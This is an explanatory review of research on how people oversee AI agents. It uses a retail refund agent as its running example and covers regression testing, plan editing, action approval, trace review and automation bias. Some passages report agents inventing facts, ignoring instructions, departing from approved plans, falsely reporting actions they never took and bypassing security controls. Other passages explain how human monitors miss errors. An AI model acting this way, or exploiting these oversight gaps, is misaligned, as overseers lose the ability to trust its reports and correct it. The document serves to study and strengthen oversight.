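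| Average correct predictions out of 5 | With explanatory trajectories | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next move, after the last round | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Destination, after the first round | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Destination, after the last round | 4.80 | 3.90 |

All four differences were statistically significant, although the results on destinations exclude six people because of a data error. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot or had taught it, or in how demanding they found the task. Asking managers whether a display helped them is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

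The teachers who saw no sample runs had a performance score, which is what many dashboards offer. One teacher "saw no change" in the score and gave up. A teacher can learn from a score that the robot is failing somewhere, but she can see from the runs where it is failing and so what to demonstrate next. The score in this study was also a fairly lenient measure, because it counted a run as a success if the robot reached either goal, even though the teachers were supposed to prefer one of them when it was close enough.

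Better understanding and better teaching went together here, but the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other. The runs may have helped only by showing the teacher which part of the grid needed work, and a busy manager might not need a deeper understanding of the policy than that.

Which runs people see also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, in which playing back the robot's behaviour improved teaching only when it showed how far the lesson had generalised. Runs from places the person had already taught, or from places the person chose, made no significant difference. This is a problem for query tools, because people may ask mostly about cases they already have in mind. A sensible display for the support lead would let her search and also show her a few cases she hadn't thought of.

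*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to use explanations to help people correct a system. The system explains how it reached each prediction, and the user explains any correction back to it. In the refund case, the display might show that a refund was refused because of the date, and the support lead could reply that the date is irrelevant when goods arrive broken. Compared with a traditional learning system, this approach increased people's understanding by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently. People had both better explanations and a better way to reply, so we can't tell from these figures how much the explanations alone contributed.

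In TAMER, a trainer normally only scores the agent's actions. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, also let the trainer name a better action ("you should have refunded this") or a situation in which the action would have been right ("refusing would be fine if the kettle weren't damaged"). Agents learned faster with this extra feedback, mostly early in training, and naming a better action helped more than naming a different situation. The trainer was another program, so the study doesn't show how much effort this feedback would take a person.

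### How many cases a trend line needs

A *performance dashboard* summarises many decisions at once. It might plot the share of refund decisions that were correct each month and break the errors down into wrong refusals, wrong refunds and needless handovers. The breakdown matters because two months with the same score can contain very different mistakes.

Small movements in a trend line usually mean very little. Suppose the agent got 90% of decisions right before an update and gets 93% right after it. The usual formula for the number of cases needed to detect such a difference is:

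n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *n* is the number of cases for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, in either direction, to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂. With shares of 0.90 and 0.93, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 cases per version.

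That makes 2,700 cases in total, which would take the support lead 90 hours to judge if each one takes two minutes. If she checks 100 cases per version instead, she has only about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement. The cases must also be independent, so 20 complaints about one badly packed delivery do not count as 20 cases.

A trend line drawn from live requests can also move because the mix of requests changes. Suppose the agent gets 95% of ordinary requests right but only 65% of those about damaged goods. If damaged goods make up about 7% of requests, its overall score is 93%. If a careless courier pushes that share up to 20%, the score drops to 89%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

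### The same cases before and after

Running both versions on the same set of past requests removes the effect of a changing mix. It can also reduce the number of cases needed, because a request that both versions get right, or both get wrong, tells the support lead nothing about which version is better. Only the requests whose results change matter. If *f* is the share of requests the update fixes and *b* is the share it breaks, the approximate number needed is:

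n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [(f + b) − (f − b)²] / (f − b)²

An update that fixes 5% of requests and breaks 2% raises the score by the same three points, from 90% to 93%. The formula then gives about 600 requests, each run through both versions. The more similar the versions are, the fewer requests she needs. If their errors were unrelated, the update would fix 9.3% of requests and break 6.3%, and she would again need about 1,350 requests, although she could still use one set for both versions.

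Of the 600 requests in this example, the update fixes 30 and breaks 12. The dashboard would show the gain of 18, but the support lead should start with the 12. They may have something in common, as in this invented breakdown:

| Correct decisions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods (40 requests) | 38 (95%) | 26 (65%) |
| All other requests (560) | 502 (90%) | 532 (95%) |
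| All requests (600) | 540 (90%) | 558 (93%) |

The average has improved while the agent has become much worse at the very thing she spent weeks coaching.

*CASPER* (2026) examines agents that fix software faults and divides the test cases into groups called slices. After one agent's model was changed, the share of faults it fixed rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but its results got worse in 13 of the 52 slices. Changing another agent's written instructions raised its average from 37.8% to 62.4%, but its results still got worse in 12 of 60 slices. Some of these declines may be due to chance, since small groups of cases produce noisy results, but it would be unwise to assume that all of them are.

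Losses also occur when a supplier replaces a model with its successor. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a text is relevant to a query, and counts the individual cases in which a new version loses an ability the old one had. The rate was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, it was 28.0% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A retailer can therefore expect some of its own cases to get worse when it switches to a model that its supplier describes as better.

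### Choosing and grading the test cases

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of test cases that covers the main kinds of work and past failures. The developer reruns the set whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the documents changes. For a learning agent, a batch of new memory entries should also trigger a rerun.

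The support lead has probably coached the agent on some of those past failures, so she should report its results on them separately from its results on cases nobody has used for coaching.

A test set built from cases the agent has handled well is an easy way to look for new failures, but it can't reveal improvement. The dashboard in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) builds such a set automatically, choosing quick tasks that passed before and then freezing the list so that any two runs are comparable. This kind of set can also produce false alarms, because agents don't always make the same decision twice. If an agent gets any given request right 90% of the time, a set made up of its past successes will score about 90% on the next run, down from 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Running the old version a second time would show how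 many results change even when the agent stays the same.

If a language model grades the results, its mistakes may depend on which version of the agent it is grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem. When the graders of 21 programming agents could also read each agent's closing message, they accepted more failed work, and the increase differed from agent to agent. Suppose two versions of the refund agent are both right 90% of the time, and the grader passes all the correct decisions. If it also passes 20% of the old version's errors and 40% of the new version's, because the new one writes more persuasive explanations, the score will rise from 92% to 94% even though the refund decisions are no better. It would be safer to have the grader compare each decision with the order record and the correct answer, without reading the agent's explanation.

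Running every case after every change can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full score from part of a run and past results on each question. The study used data from one organisation and measured how close the estimates came to the full score, not how many new failures they missed. In the refund example, an accurate estimate of 93% would not help find the 12 requests that the update broke.

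### Who has tried the newer tools

A dashboard that tracks many categories of request will raise false alarms. If it tests 20 categories at the 5% level after each update, it will flag one on average even when the agent hasn't changed. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a four-month trial of the tool AgentEval in which 8 of the 23 recorded alerts reflected real declines, 12 were borderline and 3 were false. The trial also led to 14 changes to the software. A support lead may be better than a developer at sorting such alerts because it takes judgement about the work, but the trial was in software development.

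The same is true of the research on whether a better diagnosis leads to a better agent. *Insights Generator* (2026) tests reports that describe patterns in an agent's recorded runs. Professional software engineers who build agents received a report from either the paper's tool or a simpler one, without knowing which, and had up to two hours to improve an agent. Those with reports from the paper's tool got better results on both sets of tasks. On one set, however, their agents solved 20.49% of the 144 tasks, compared with 19.44% for the unmodified agent, a difference of about one and a half tasks that could easily be chance.

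The tool introduced in *SkillLens* (2026) comes closest to the display a support lead would want. It compares versions of an agent's skills, shows which cases changed between them, and lets the user edit a skill and rerun the agent. The 20 participants in its study had experience with agents, benchmarks or debugging tools. There seems to be no comparable test with domain experts. They might be quicker to see that all 12 newly refused customers had received something broken, but they might also struggle to reach those cases in the software.

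## Reviewing plans, actions and results

Comparing two versions of an agent can show a support lead that it has started refusing refunds for damaged goods, but it doesn't stop the next refusal from reaching a customer. To prevent that, she has to step in while the agent is working or before its result takes effect. How well this protects customers depends on at which points the software lets her step in and how many errors she notices.

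### Four points of intervention

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source research prototype from Microsoft for supervising an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Suppose the support lead uses an agent of this kind to claim compensation from the courier that broke the kettle. She can step in at four points:

1. *Editing the plan.* The agent asks a question if her request is unclear, then lists the steps it intends to take in ordinary language. She can rewrite the steps or comment on them, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. She might tell it to use the retailer's business account instead of the courier's public claims page.
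2. *Taking over.* She can pause the agent, use its web browser herself and then let it continue. The agent can also ask for her help, though its instructions tell it to do its best without her first.
3. *Approving an action.* The software holds back actions that may be hard to reverse, such as submitting the claim, until she approves them.
4. *Checking the result.* The agent presents its answer, and she can read through what it did, look at screenshots or ask follow-up questions.

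Correcting the agent early leaves less to undo, but at the planning stage she can judge only what it intends to do. Checking the finished task also matters because Magentic-UI can turn it into a saved plan for similar tasks. If she saves a plan with an error she missed, the agent may repeat the error when it handles the next broken parcel.

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated user to estimate how much occasional help improves an agent's accuracy. The simulated user was a second language model that had a human-written plan for each question. On 162 research questions from a standard test called GAIA, the agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with the simulated user's help. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none, which could account for much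 of the gain. It was also always available, which a real person might not be.

### Editing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. In the study, 248 crowdworkers were given six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. About half could edit the plan before the agent started, and about half could approve or change each action as it worked. Some could do both and some neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared.

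The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Plan quality without editing | Plan quality with editing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | Yes, better |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | No |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | Yes, worse |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | Yes, worse |
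| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | Yes, worse |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | Yes, worse |

People's edits improved one faulty plan but made all three perfect plans worse. For the alarm, 89% to 95% of results were correct in the groups that couldn't edit, compared with 75% to 82% in the groups that could. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody could get the right result without editing that plan, and only 10% to 13% got it with editing. The fault came partly from this limit in the software, so people may have missed it even if they understood currency exchange well.

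Editing also didn't help people judge which plans to trust. Only 3% to 21% of participants who couldn't edit distrusted each of the three faulty plans, and the figures were similarly low for those who could. He and colleagues think the plans looked convincing because they were tidy and covered most of what the task required.

These participants knew nothing about the tasks that the agent didn't, because the written description contained everything relevant. A support lead knows things the agent can't work out from her request, for example that the courier handles business claims faster. When Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, seven edited plans, usually to add a preference. Plan editing is therefore probably more useful for supplying missing knowledge than for finding errors in the plan. Breaking the request into small choices is another way to supply that knowledge.

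Stepping in during the work was a little more useful in He and colleagues' study. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 23% got a correct result if they could change individual actions, compared with 6% if they couldn't. Results didn't improve significantly on the other five tasks. Across all six, 56% of results were correct when people could change both the plan and the actions, and 54% when they could change neither. Stepping in also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

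Participants also couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. One suggested working in rounds, with a test run before each revision. Magentic-UI does allow changes midway, but three of its 12 users complained that the agent hadn't taken their changes into account.

### Approving actions

An agent that asked permission for every click would be useless, so the software has to choose when to ask. In Magentic-UI, a developer first labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software always asks before uploading a file, which is labeled always irreversible, and doesn't ask before scrolling, which is labeled never irreversible. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because the button could say "Next" or "Pay now", so a separate language model decides case by case.

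Half of the 12 users thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, because they saw little risk in it. Users wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had asked for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, to tell the agent what to do instead. A support lead would probably want that too, since the agent can't learn from a rejected £40 refund that the kettle cost £45.

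A reviewer scores a *hit* when she stops a faulty action and a *miss* when she approves one. Stopping a sound action is a *false alarm*. Misses are a form of *overreliance*, which means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong.

In an invented example, the refund agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, and 20 of them are faulty. The support lead catches 65% of the faulty actions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

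| | She flags it | She approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty action | 13 hits | 7 misses | 20 |
| Sound action | 49 false alarms | 931 correct approvals | 980 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

Nearly four out of five of her flags are false alarms, even though she correctly passes about 95% of the sound actions, because there are 49 times as many sound actions as faulty ones. If the agent improves until only 5 actions in 1,000 are faulty, she will catch about 3 and raise about 50 false alarms. Checking becomes less rewarding as the agent gets better, so she may be tempted to flag less and would then miss more of the faulty actions.

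Whether stopping 13 faulty actions justifies 49 false alarms depends on how much time the false alarms take and how much harm the faulty actions would do. If she needs five minutes to check a false alarm and let the action proceed, 49 of them take about four hours, or 19 minutes for each faulty action she stops. Spending 19 minutes is reasonable to prevent a wrong refund on an expensive coffee machine, but not to prevent a free return label from being sent by mistake.

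The software that chooses which actions to show her also misses some faulty actions and flags some sound ones. Suppose it shows her only 200 of the 1,000 actions, including 16 of the 20 faulty ones. She can't catch the other four, however carefully she reads. At the same rates as before, she stops about 10 faulty actions and raises about 9 false alarms. She has a fifth as much to read, but about three more faulty actions get through.

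A high *approval rate*, the share of requests a reviewer approves, can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is careless. In the first example, the support lead approves 93.8% of the actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%. To tell whether a reviewer is careless, someone has to check a sample of approved refunds against the order records. Neither Mozannar and colleagues nor He and colleagues report how often people approved the agent's requests.

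### Watching the agent on a misleading page

Some products let a person watch the agent work and stop it at any moment. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), using web pages designed to trick visitors. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the cart. A support lead's agent could encounter the same kind of design on a courier's website, where a pre-ticked box might add insurance to every future parcel.

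Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could pause the recording, show approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. They couldn't take over and correct the agent.

According to the paper's text, supervision reduced the risk of falling for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in 10, no difference in 4 and a worse result in 2. Some improvements were large. For instance, 80% of people supervising the agent avoided the ticked box, compared with 33% of people working alone.

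However, this comparison combines what the person contributed with what the agent did by itself. In an earlier test without people, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five.

| What Operator did without a person | Number of sites | People who avoided the trick alone | People who avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trick | 11 | 70% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
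| Stopped to ask | 5 | 20% to 45% | 25% to 82% |

The supervised results were nearly perfect on the sites where Operator needed no help. On the five where it stopped to ask, the outcome depended much more on the person, and people often let the agent continue. Only a quarter avoided creating an unnecessary account, and only a third found a detail hidden in the terms. This suggests that asking for approval at the right moment is not enough if the person can't see what is wrong with the request. Only about a dozen people supervised the agent on each site, so the percentages for each site are rough.

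Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. When they avoided a trick, it was often because they had stopped the agent for doing something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

The screen probably made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan in one panel and the web page in another, and eight people said they kept switching between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. Tang and colleagues recommend marking on the web page what the agent has read and which options it considered. They also suggest letting the person choose when several options are reasonable. For a courier claim,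 the agent might show the support lead both the cash offer and the larger credit note.

### Checking the result

Most people who delegate a task to an agent don't want to watch it work, so they come back later and read the *trace*, the record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

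The first study appears to draw on the same 12 sessions as the Magentic-UI user study, since the tasks and many of the participants' remarks match. Participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The table shows how often the person and the agent together reached a wrong result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results |
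|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The errors were small but changed the answer. In the aquarium task, the agent invented a child's ticket price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the trace incorrectly showed three items in the cart instead of two, and the participant believed it. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

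People's idea of a correct result also changed as they worked. Some added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different layout once they had the list. One knew that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. Similarly, a support lead might ask for compensation for the kettle, then decide after seeing the courier's offer that she would prefer a credit for future deliveries. A trace can't show whether the agent met a requirement she hadn't thought of yet.

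Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. In each, the person could click on an item to see the relevant screenshot:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order.
- *Citation* was a short written explanation with links to the evidence.
- *Specification* listed the requirements, with ticks for those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

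For a refund, the last display might list a requirement that the photo shows damage and an assumption that the customer wants money rather than a new kettle.

The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
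|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 hits out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the Specification tasks may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows that an agent looked up the delivery date, checked the photo and applied the policy, but it can hide that the photo showed a different kettle.

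Some people felt lost in the Specification display without the order of events and went back to the full trace. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace. The new display also showed which requirements the agent had met, which it had contradicted and which it couldn't confirm. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

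Hedges' *g* in the table is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
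| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published figures imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because the number of right answers they wrongly flagged fell from two to none. The new display may have helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the time saved includes the possibility of no effect.

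The display's green ticks could explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A commercial product that summarised the agent's trace would have the same problem. As with the agent's messages to customers, "refund paid" should get a tick only when the payment system confirms it.

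Real reviewing is harder than this experiment in one respect. Participants were asked to judge each answer, and half of the answers were wrong, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who finds 54% of errors under those conditions could easily find fewer when 20 actions in 1,000 are faulty and customers are waiting. But the experiment's questions came from a general test of web research, whereas a support lead would know from experience that a £400 refund for a toaster is far too high.

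The list of assumptions is probably the most useful idea for the support lead. Several participants praised it in the second study, and two of them used it to find errors. In the third study, three participants disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it if the task had been their own. An agent would be annoying if it asked about every small decision, but it can list the decisions it made without asking. If a refund agent reports "I assumed the 30 days run from the order date", the support lead can quickly see that it should have used the delivery date.

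### Failures that are hard to notice

The failures in these experiments were mostly wrong answers. People who use agents at work also complain about how the agent behaves on the way to the answer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and agents, many of them about programming. A language model found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and the researchers sorted the 6,623 incidents into 23 categories. The four most common were:

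| What the agent did | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |

The problems in the last two rows weaken two of the four points of intervention. Approving a plan is less useful if the agent then does something else, and checking a result is less useful if the agent's report is false. Readers can't tell from the posts how often either happens, because people mostly write about incidents that annoyed them. The posts also include more complaints about agents that took consequential actions without asking (4.2%) than about agents that asked too much (1.2%). Users may mind the first more, or they may just find it more interesting to write about.

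The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Only 5% worked in management, while 45% were software engineers.

People tended to rate failures as more severe when they thought them harder to notice. The correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing a security control and exposing private information got the highest severity ratings, while asking for permission too often, which is easy to notice, got one of the lowest. If these ratings are accurate, the faults a support lead notices in her agent from day to day will mostly be minor.

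These ratings describe what people expect to notice, and nobody tested what they do notice. People may also have rated a failure as more serious when the scenario suggested that it could go on undetected. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Mittal and colleagues relate this to earlier research in which people gave more weight to risks they had read about than to risks they knew from experience. Another, simpler reason may be that people can report having experienced a failure only if they noticed it.

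The survey also asked what participants would do after each failure. Among people who had experienced one, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36% of suggestions), which is a weak defence against an agent that ignores instructions. People tended to suggest restricting the agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking the work themselves when it had made a false report. Both remedies seem sensible for refunds, where the retailer can use the hard limits and payment-record checks described earlier.

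Mittal and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. These figures don't show how often users approve the agent's requests to act.

The survey suggests that staff will report more kinds of problems if managers show them examples. Before reading any scenarios, participants described a failure from memory, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, they reported having experienced all 23 between them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about an agent flattering its user or apologising excessively had seen it happen, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. If the support lead asks her team whether the refund agent has done anything odd this month, she will probably hear about a few memorable cases. She would learn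 more by showing them short examples, such as an agent that reports a refund it never paid, and asking whether they have seen anything similar.

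## Whether overseers stay effective over time

A support lead may catch most of her refund agent's mistakes in its first month and far fewer a year later. By then she may trust the agent more, read its decisions less attentively, know less about what happens in her department, and be out of practice at deciding refunds herself.

In 1983, Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, an operator's skills and awareness decline as an automated system takes over more of the work, so she is worst prepared just when she is needed. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the closely related "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, in which people who used to do a task passively receive information about it and then struggle when they have to step in.

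Four separate causes can make an overseer less effective, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Main remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She accepts the agent's answer instead of looking at the case | Decide before seeing the answer | Short experiments |
| Lapses of attention | Errors are so rare that her mind wanders | Planted errors, breaks, rotation, less to review | Proposals |
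| Loss of situation awareness | She no longer knows what the agent is dealing with | Keep part of the work with people | Indirect |
| Loss of skill | She can no longer decide a difficult case well | Regular practice without the agent | Proposals |

### Automation bias

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that automation bias is most likely when a system usually works. If the agent has been right about the last 200 refunds, the support lead can reasonably turn to other work, but she will then approve the 201st because the earlier ones were right.

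Seeing the agent's answer first affects what an overseer looks for, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. If the agent recommends refusing a refund because the customer wrote too late, on day 34, she may check the date, find it correct and never open the customer's photo of the cracked kettle.

There is a little evidence about managers in particular. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, cites a study by the consultancy BCG and a Boston University professor. The study found that managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. The article gives no figures, and the finding is about how people react to a label, not how their checking changes over months.

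Far more experiments have measured how well people and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, the measure used earlier for the Microsoft displays.

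| Performance of human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the human alone and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
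| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but clearly better than people alone. One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

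About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and only about 10% came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Approving a refund is a decision task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the support lead does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, her reviews should help as long as she knows refunds better than the agent does. If the agent becomes better than her, her corrections could make its decisions worse on average.

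She still has reason to keep reviewing, because the experiments mostly measured average performance, which hardly changes if a reviewer prevents one disastrous payment in a thousand. They also did not follow the same overseers for months, so they can't show whether overseers become less effective over time. People also reject good advice, so automation bias is not the only explanation for the shortfall.

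The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so the many studies that use them may understate what a professional can gain. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated stage, and they describe their comparisons between kinds of study as exploratory.

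### Deciding before seeing the answer

If the agent's answer influences the reviewer, one possible remedy is to hide it until she has formed her own opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which were sometimes wrong.

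In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. The researchers compared these with three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that push people to think at the moment of decision:

- *Update*: the person decides alone, then sees the suggestion and can change her answer.
- *Wait*: the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- *On demand*: the suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

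People relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better without any AI. The main comparison pools the three designs, so it doesn't show how well deciding first works by itself. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports deciding first more directly. In that study, people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

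Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. If a retailer makes such a feature optional, some of the reviewers who need it will therefore probably turn it off.

Deciding every case before seeing the agent's decision would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. At two minutes per case, the support lead would need 33 hours a month to decide 1,000 refunds herself. She could instead do this for 50 cases chosen at random, which would take less than two hours. This wouldn't catch errors in the other 950, but it would show how often she disagrees with the agent when it hasn't influenced her.

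### Attention when errors are rare

A reviewer can be sceptical of the agent and still miss an error because she has stopped concentrating. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight will eventually fail. They also describe "learned carelessness", a term from the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey. Each time a reviewer skips a check and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to skip the next one.

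For AI agents, much of the evidence consists of users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues quote software developers who find the constant checking "stultifying", and they cite several descriptions of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. These accounts make the problem believable, but they don't show how quickly attention declines or how many errors get through. Reviewers at a refund desk whose agent makes few mistakes would be working in conditions that favor approval fatigue.

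Planting known errors among the agent's decisions is a way to measure attention as well as a possible remedy. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund decisions, the support lead caught 13 of the 20 faulty ones, but in practice nobody would know that there were 20. Suppose the retailer adds 20 planted errors and she catches 13 of those, or 65%. If she also catches 13 real errors that month, the estimated number of real errors is:

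13 / 0.65 = 20

So she has probably missed about seven real errors. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, which means she could have missed between about 3 and 17. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting obvious errors, such as a £900 refund for a £45 kettle, would make her look more attentive than she is.

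Planted errors would also double the number of errors she sees, which might itself keep her alert. The software must stop planted errors from reaching customers and keep them out of the agent's memory and training data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining, but they don't test whether this improves reviewing.

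They also propose enforced breaks and shifts, and *rotation*, in which people move between tasks or switch between doing the same task with and without AI. They argue that these measures have the practical advantage of not depending on a tired person to notice that she is tired. This seems right, but again they offer no trial with people who supervise agents. Rotation could also do harm, because a colleague who takes over the refund queue on Thursday may not know what the support lead learned from the courier on Wednesday.

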